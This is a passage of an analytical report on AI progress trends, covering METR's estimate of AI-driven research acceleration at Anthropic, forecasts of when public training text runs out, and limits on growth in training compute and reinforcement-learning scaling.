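The most direct evidence of a second acceleration comes from inside one developer, Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers.

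METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
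| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2× (plausibly 1.3× to 3×) |

The baseline period begins in March 2024, so it mostly falls after the break that Epoch found in the ECI. The new acceleration would be in addition to the first one.

The public ECI doesn't clearly show this acceleration. Epoch says the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024. Unreleased models explain some of the difference between the ECI and the AECI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. This could overstate the acceleration if the earlier part of the series contains only models that Anthropic had already released, because the newer models would enter the trend earlier relative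 to their release.

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to ability.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's very uncertain guess is that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

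Outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models for the work.

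Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Progress depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. With compute growing 5× a year and methods improving 3.5×, the combined growth is 17.5× a year. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale gives 17.5², or about 306×. Compute still contributes only 5×, so methods would have to improve about 61× a year, which is 3.3 times their old rate on the same scale.

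Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times. New methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of Cotra's factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure for today to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as research advances, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

Such a large speed-up is hard to confirm from outside. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised experiment in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The experiment compared two AI models, so the total benefit over using no AI should be larger. But it was a pilot with a single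 task whose result is easy to measure, unlike the results of most research.

If METR is right about the cause, AI labour is supplying part of the progress at Anthropic, so the calendar trend there depends less directly on growth in training compute than Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their model of a compute slowdown. The assessment doesn't test how far AI labour could make up for slower growth in compute, because Anthropic's researchers still had growing amounts of it for training and experiments. In Cotra's calculation, experiments remain half of what produces new methods, so slower growth in compute would still slow progress unless AI labour grew fast enough to compensate.

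## Forecasts of when public text runs out

All the trends so far come from years when developers could train on more text each year. The best-known forecast of when public text will run out comes from Epoch AI. In 2022 its researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, and in 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Their estimate of the stock of text is uncertain by a factor of ten, but that uncertainty hardly affects the date as long as demand keeps growing exponentially. Since 2025, however, the largest disclosed training sets have grown much more slowly than the forecast assumed.

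### From web pages to a date

Villalobos and colleagues compared the stock of usable public text with the size of the largest training sets over time. Their forecast date is when the two become equal.

"Will we run out of data?" first estimates the number of pages in Google's index. If a word appears on one web page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Repeating this with 100 words of different frequencies gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raised the median to 510 trillion. The paper's upper bound is 3,100 trillion tokens, which is its estimate of all the text that internet users have ever uploaded, including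 pages that search engines can't reach.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted this stock for quality and repetition. They concluded from experiments with filters that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They capped the gain from repetition at a factor of 5, well below the maximum in Muennighoff's experiments, because the later passes waste so much compute. If 20% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable and each counts three times, the result is about 300 trillion effective tokens, which is also their central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

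For demand, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training sets grew 2.4× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.0×). They also made a second projection from training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

This projection flattens after about 2030 because they expected compute growth to slow. They gave the two projections equal weight and found that demand for text would reach the available stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run would then use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times Mohri and colleagues' figure for the largest current runs.

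### Why the date moved by four years

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated when text would run out under two projections of demand. Their median dates were early and mid-2024 for high-quality text, and 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text. They called their assumptions unrealistic for leaving out major improvements in data efficiency, and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

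The 2022 forecast counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web text works better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models can usefully train for several epochs, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The combined increase is 10- to 25-fold. Demand growing 2.4× a year takes 2.6 to 3.7 years to increase that much, which accounts for most of the delay.

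Stanford's AI Index still repeated the old forecast in April 2024, when Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, already thought that public text would last another five or six years (Quach, 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*).

The 2022 forecast was roughly accurate about demand for training text. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of all high-quality text. Its mistake was to assume that 2022 quality standards would not change. The 2024 estimate could have the same weakness, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models can benefit from text that strict filters discard.

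### How much the stock matters

If the largest training set had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock of S trillion after

t = ln(S/15) / ln(g) years

| Growth of training sets | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year | 3.0 years | 4.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 2.5× a year | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.7× a year | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |

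If demand for training text grows 2.5× a year, a tenfold uncertainty in the stock of public text makes the date it runs out uncertain by only two and a half years. The date would come nine months sooner if website owners blocked access to half of the usable text. If web text grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, a decade of the extra growth would delay the date by only about a year.

The growth rate matters more. The top row uses the low end of the 2024 interval, and the bottom row uses Epoch AI's more recent estimate for language datasets. If growth slowed to 1.2× a year, the tenfold uncertainty in the stock would mean more than 12 years of uncertainty in when the text runs out.

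### Small models trained on extra text

The median date of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training. Many developers instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. With compute fixed, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold means using √5, or about 2.2, times as much text on a model 2.2 times smaller.

If every leading developer did this, the stock would run out in 2027, about a year earlier. Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters 100-fold would take ten times as much text and bring the date forward to 2025. Both ratios are plausible, since Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 11 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule prescribes, and the 8-billion-parameter version on almost 100 times as many.

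Developers who overtrain their models could also save text by overtraining less. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with about 10^25 FLOP, but the optimal amount for that much compute under the Chinchilla rule is only about 6 trillion. The rule may not suit V4-Pro, because it was fitted to models that use every parameter for each token, but a developer short of text could still train a larger model on fewer tokens and accept higher running costs.

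Developers could still train larger models after the stock of public text had run out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models trained on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could improve as much as they would with up to 100 times more compute and unlimited text. That improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow over three to six years before levelling off.

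### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Dataset sizes disclosed since 2024 can be used to check the forecast of demand for training data. The last column projects dataset sizes forward from Llama 3's, assuming growth of 2.5× a year.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images | 38 trillion |
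| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 38 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 51 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 31 trillion, including images | 75 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 109 trillion |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video | 118 trillion |

The figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is the sum of the 16 trillion tokens used for its predecessor, Kimi K2, and the roughly 15 trillion that Raschka reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The figure for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling comes from Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

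Demand followed the trend until April 2025, when the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3. Since then the largest disclosed training set has grown by only about 1.2× a year, even with Inkling's total including media other than text. None of these sets comes near 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the effective stock.

The slowdown could mean that good text is getting harder to find, but developers may also have chosen to invest in better text or more reinforcement learning instead. V4-Pro offers evidence for both explanations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion, almost as many as V4-Pro. V4-Flash activates only about a quarter as many parameters as V4-Pro, so the size of the corpus seems to have determined how much text each model got. But DeepSeek apparently went through the corpus only about once.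 Since a few more passes help almost as much as new text, a developer very short of text would probably have repeated it.

Token counts can also include many duplicates. According to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), the English web dataset FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, but full deduplication would leave 3 to 4 trillion. Its developers kept the duplicates because removing them all made models worse.

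Projects that rely on open datasets have less room to grow. The open project Marin combined 152 datasets containing 25 trillion tokens, of which about 23 trillion remained after deduplication (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). This is not much more than the 18 trillion tokens planned for its largest model (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

### What developers do not disclose

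The table covers only developers who publish a figure. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's table, which ends in August 2025, has no entries for Claude or Gemini models. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure seems to be an estimate from training compute.

Training compute gives a rough estimate of how much data the largest developers may be using. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule prescribes about 41 trillion tokens, or 91 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. Some undisclosed training sets could therefore be close to the trend.

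Even developers who publish the total amount of their training data rarely say what it contains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public sources, third-party material and synthetic data, but gives no amounts. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate data documentation (*Inkling*, 2026). DeepSeek lists public internet data and licensed data. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* notes that Moonshot has not disclosed how the training data for Kimi K2.6 differ from those for earlier versions. Without such details, outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of public human text was used to train a model.

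### Closed platforms and smaller languages

The forecast counts text that a search engine can index, but AI developers can't always collect it or get permission to train on it. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese publishers are adding bans on AI training and the platforms WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers.

Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content by one count, compared with 49% for English. At that share, the indexed web would contain less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering. These shares are uncertain, since Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates for English from 20% to 59%. Social media contains much more Chinese text. Educating Silicon estimates that ten years of Weibo posts amount to about 38 trillion tokens, so the shortage seems to come mainly from limited access. The Chinese government plans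 to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

Smaller languages already have too little text for a large model. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Norwegian corpus that grew from 25 billion to 88 billion tokens, partly through news articles and transcripts from the public broadcaster NRK. Under the Chinchilla rule, the larger corpus is enough to train a model with about 4 billion parameters.

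Developers fill the shortfall with text in other languages and code. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that aimed for about 20 trillion tokens and used English collections such as FineWeb-Edu. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a European model trained on 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. About 80% of those tokens were English, mathematics and code, which leaves an average of about 60 billion for each of the other languages.

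### Has crawlable text already run out?

Yang Hongxia, a professor at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and founder of the company InfiX.ai, told a conference in September 2026 that no publicly crawlable data is left. Yang said that scaling laws still work but that people discuss them less because the data has run out, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026). Yang proposes to continue scaling by merging thousands of specialised models trained on local data.

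The report gives no figures for the claim, and the claim's accuracy depends on what counts as crawlable. The Common Crawl archive holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, developers can get 13 to 52 trillion tokens from it, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion falls within this range. Yang may therefore be roughly right about text that anyone can take from the archive and pass through ordinary filters. But the indexed web is about four times as large as the archive, so companies with their own crawlers should be able to find more.

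New web pages don't necessarily add to the stock of usable training text. DeepSeek removes mass-produced, automatically generated text from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, so if the web grows mainly through such text, it would supply little more for training.

### How much other text exists

Most human text is outside the public web. The table groups Educating Silicon's estimates and shows how long each source would delay a shortage if developers could use every token. The calculation starts with 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text and assumes that demand grows 2.5× a year.

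| Source | Tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Speech from online video, podcasts, radio and television | 13 trillion | Under 2 months |
| Private program code | 20 trillion | 2 months |
| All books, scientific papers, patents and US federal court files | 25 trillion | 3 months |
| Posts on X, Weibo and Facebook | 190 trillion | 14 months |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | 2.2 years |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | 2.8 years |

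All these sources together would delay a shortage by less than three and a half years, because each extra year of growth takes 2.5 times as much text as the one before.

YouTube accounts for about half of the transcribed speech. Educating Silicon assumed that a quarter of YouTube's 14.7 billion public videos contain useful speech, averaging about ten minutes a video and 140 words a minute. OpenAI has reportedly already transcribed YouTube videos for training. Scanned documents would add somewhat more text, but access can be expensive. US federal courts charge 10 cents a page, so downloading all their files would cost around $1 billion. Books and papers may still be more useful per token than other text, and DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and other long documents when it built its corpus.

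Private messages and email are the only sources in the table that could delay a shortage by more than about a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps together would add about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use this text on a large scale, because doing so would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to legal challenges. The text is also split among competing companies and is probably lower in quality.

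Images and video are harder to compare with text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that an image, or a second of video, is worth about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video figure seems too low for their own assumptions. A trillion seconds of YouTube uploads a year for ten years would be worth 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion they state. Correcting this would roughly triple the video total. But if most of the useful information is in the speech, a second of video is worth less than 5 tokens. These conversions don't show whether video can replace text.

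Text from users and AI agents is the only source that might grow as fast as demand. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 49 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any training set in the earlier table. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year.

Models generate most of this text, so it raises the same questions as other synthetic text. The new information is in what users write and in the results agents get when they run code or look something up. If that made up a tenth of the 49 trillion tokens, it would supply about 5 trillion a year, less than the existing stock of speech on YouTube. DeepSeek added data from agents late in V4's training to improve the model's coding, a narrower use than replacing web text.

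## How long training compute can keep growing

Compute could become scarce as well as text. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5× a year, while the compute of newly sold AI chips now grows only 2.5× a year. Developers can outpace the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of them and running them for longer. On current plans, a run that keeps to the 5× trend would strain even the largest data centre by early 2028.

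### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run's compute depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each has grown since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50× to 1.91×) | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37× to 1.71×) | 33% |
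| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36× to 1.48×) | 27% |

These rates multiply to 3.6× a year, but Epoch directly measured 4.2× for the same period and attributes the gap to missing data for some models. The 5× figure starts in 2020 and covers the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest.

The improvement of 1.49× a year in chips' performance per dollar was uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

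### Why runs should stop getting longer

A developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods of that date. Waiting leaves less time to train but allows the use of better chips and methods. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g, and the run has to finish by a fixed date. Starting d years before that date gives effective compute proportional to d·e^(−gd), which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, which gives

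d = 1/ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach its limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several sites.

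The limit on the length of a training run depends on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. If they improved by only 1.6× a year, Gundlach's estimate for a fixed model size and dataset, the best length would be nearly 16 months. At Ho's guess of 10× a year, it would be under five months, although some of those gains come after the main run and wouldn't affect when to start it.

### The largest run's share of world capacity

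New computing capacity has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about 6×. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives an earlier Epoch estimate of 3.3× a year for total capacity since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

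If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year and capacity grows 2.5×, the run's share of capacity doubles every year. A share of 10% would reach 100% in about 3.3 years (log₂ 10).

The largest known training run used much less than 10% of the computation the world's AI chips can perform in a year. Epoch AI lists that run as xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the end of 2025, the world had operational AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 30% of full speed these chips could perform 1.5 × 10^29 operations in a year. Grok 4 used about 0.3% of that. If the share doubles every year, it will reach 100% in a little over eight years. Even a large error in the starting share changes the date by only a few years, because halving the share adds one year.

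The calculation also leaves out the length of runs. A longer run uses more compute without using more chips at once. As long as runs lengthen by 1.4× a year, the share of chips in use at any moment has to grow only 1.43× a year to sustain the 5× trend, and would take 6.5 years to rise from 10% to 100%. Once runs stop lengthening, that share also has to double every year.

In practice, a developer can use well under 100% of the world's AI compute for training, because many companies compete for chips and each developer also needs them for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and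 quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Finally, the simple model treats capacity growth as fixed. Chipmakers and data centre builders could expand faster in response to demand if they can obtain the money, power and components.

### Fitting the trend into one data centre

Known construction plans allow a more concrete check. The table extends the 5× trend from Grok 4 and shows how long the largest data centre would take to complete a training run of that size if its chips ran at 30% of full speed.

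| Date | Compute on trend | Largest data centre, in H100 equivalents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 4 months |
| January 2028 | 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion, planned) | 9.6 months |

A training run that keeps up with the trend is feasible at one site now, but by early 2028 it would exceed the nine-month limit. Lower-precision arithmetic could cut these times by up to half. Reinforcement learning would lengthen them, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of full speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

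Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The step from Colossus 2 to Hyperion implies growth of only about 2.2× a year. Developers would have to train across several sites to keep training compute growing at the old rate.

Epoch has limited data on closed models released after early 2025, so it could have missed a recent slowdown in the 5× trend.

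### Reinforcement learning from a small base

A developer can expand one stage of training much faster than the whole budget if that stage starts small. Suppose reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, takes 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by 5.5.

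The early models were at the low end of this range. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for R1, or 20% of its pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower share for the related model R1-Zero, 3.75% measured in chip-hours. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was under 1%. OpenAI's o3 appeared four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, almost certainly for reinforcement learning.

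Epoch forecast that if such jumps continued every three to five months, the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs by 2026. Its growth would then slow to the overall rate, which Epoch put at 4× a year at the time, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

Developers appear to have expanded reinforcement learning rapidly. Khatri and colleagues report that between Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI made a jump similar to OpenAI's. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel described the leading developers as "laser focused" on scaling reinforcement learning and credited it with major gains in capability. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

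The most specific figure comes from Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which reports that the software company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the underlying model. The article extends this to frontier developers, but a coding company's model is weak evidence about them, and they disclose little about how they divide their compute. Epoch's forecast of convergence is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Benchmark scores have not shown the slowdown in progress that Epoch thought might follow. Either the rapid expansion lasted longer than expected, or better methods and better training problems made up for its end.

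### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate R on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. Instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

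R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing.

An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data implied that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. The choice of formula matters less at high compute, where the S-curve approaches a power law with the same ceiling.

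The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who reaches a plateau can therefore still improve performance, but has to change something other than the length of the run. The successful forecast covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the tenfold jumps between OpenAI's models.

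*Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives the same kind of saturation from a model of how GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes a language model during training. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem before an update also saturates. It rose with compute at first, because further attempts reduce noise and uncover rare successes on hard problems, and then stopped rising. In one set of runs, they tried up to 2,048 attempts and 512 still worked best. They argue that this is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as a larger model stops helping when the training text is fixed.

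### How pre-training limits reinforcement learning

If developers run short of text, reinforcement learning may not make up for less pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line to the middle of the S-curve, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models with a lower pre-training loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

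A 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. If the pattern holds for frontier models, a shortage of text would also reduce the returns to reinforcement learning.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20% to 28% in the extrapolation. Because this share changes slowly, reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow at about the same rate as total compute, as Epoch expected. The exact percentages may not apply outside chess. Reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but, in larger models, barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. More pre-training often improved the 16-attempt success rate more than reinforcement learning did.

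Choosing a suitable metric can make reinforcement learning more predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video-game environments. Average game scores did not change smoothly with compute, so they compared agents level by level and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings rose by 224 to 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage would beat the weaker one about 80% of the time. Trends fitted to smaller runs extrapolated well to runs up to 100 times larger. But in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws will not exist for every environment.

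Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic about the returns. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he points out that pre-training provides information with every token, whereas a reinforcement-learning attempt of 10,000 tokens may provide only a pass or fail, which is at most one bit. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that matching the benefit of using 100 times more compute to answer questions would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

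Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points taken from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that Khatri's best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but performance can still level off even if it improves faster with compute.

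### Construction, power and money

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those that will open by the end of 2028 should already be planned or under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power used by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by New York State. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors. These obstacles can delay growth without permanently capping it. Growth continued after an earlier slowdown, which Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tentatively attributes to the need for large dedicated clusters once training runs exceeded about 10^22 FLOP.

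Money may be a firmer limit. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, still too little to meet demand for compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. These companies' spending has grown about 70% a year, while performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows 2.5× a year, which matches the observed growth.

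In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Faster growth would then depend more on borrowing and outside investors. If the leading developers could no longer raise their share of the world's chips, total spending would have to grow 3.4× a year for their training compute to grow 5× a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $11 trillion in 2029, about a third of the current US economy. Epoch considers even 4× annual compute growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

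Training also has to compete for chips with running models for users. Epoch roughly estimates that demand for tokens from AI models grows about 10× a year, while the capacity to generate them grows 3× to 4×. Unmet demand gives investors a reason to build more capacity, but it also makes using chips for training more expensive. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

### What the developers plan

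The main evidence against an early slowdown is what the largest developers have already bought or ordered. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to growth in computing power of about 4× a year. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, Anthropic's compute would grow about 6× a year and OpenAI's about 4.5×. Higher rental prices make the real figures lower, at least for 2026.

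Revenue has supported this spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company also agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this let one developer's compute grow faster than the world's supply, but only by using chips that another developer could have used.

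OpenAI's longer-term plans imply slower growth. The company forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year from 2025. Its computing power would grow perhaps 3.3× a year if chips keep becoming more energy-efficient at the recent rate. OpenAI could still increase the compute used in its largest training run by 5× a year if it assigned a growing share of its chips to that run, leaving a smaller share for experiments and users.

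New supply could also outpace the trend. The combined computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One quarter at one supplier doesn't establish a trend, but a few such increases would raise the 2.5× figure.

Growth close to the old rate therefore seems possible through 2027. After that, it would probably slow towards the growth rate of total capacity, 2.5× to 3× a year, unless AI revenue can finance a much larger expansion. Even if spending stopped rising, developers would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be faster.

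## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasts about text and compute extend past trends into conditions nobody has observed yet. Researchers have made them since the early years of deep learning, and several are now old enough to check. Some trends broke soon after publication, and some predicted slowdowns have not happened.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

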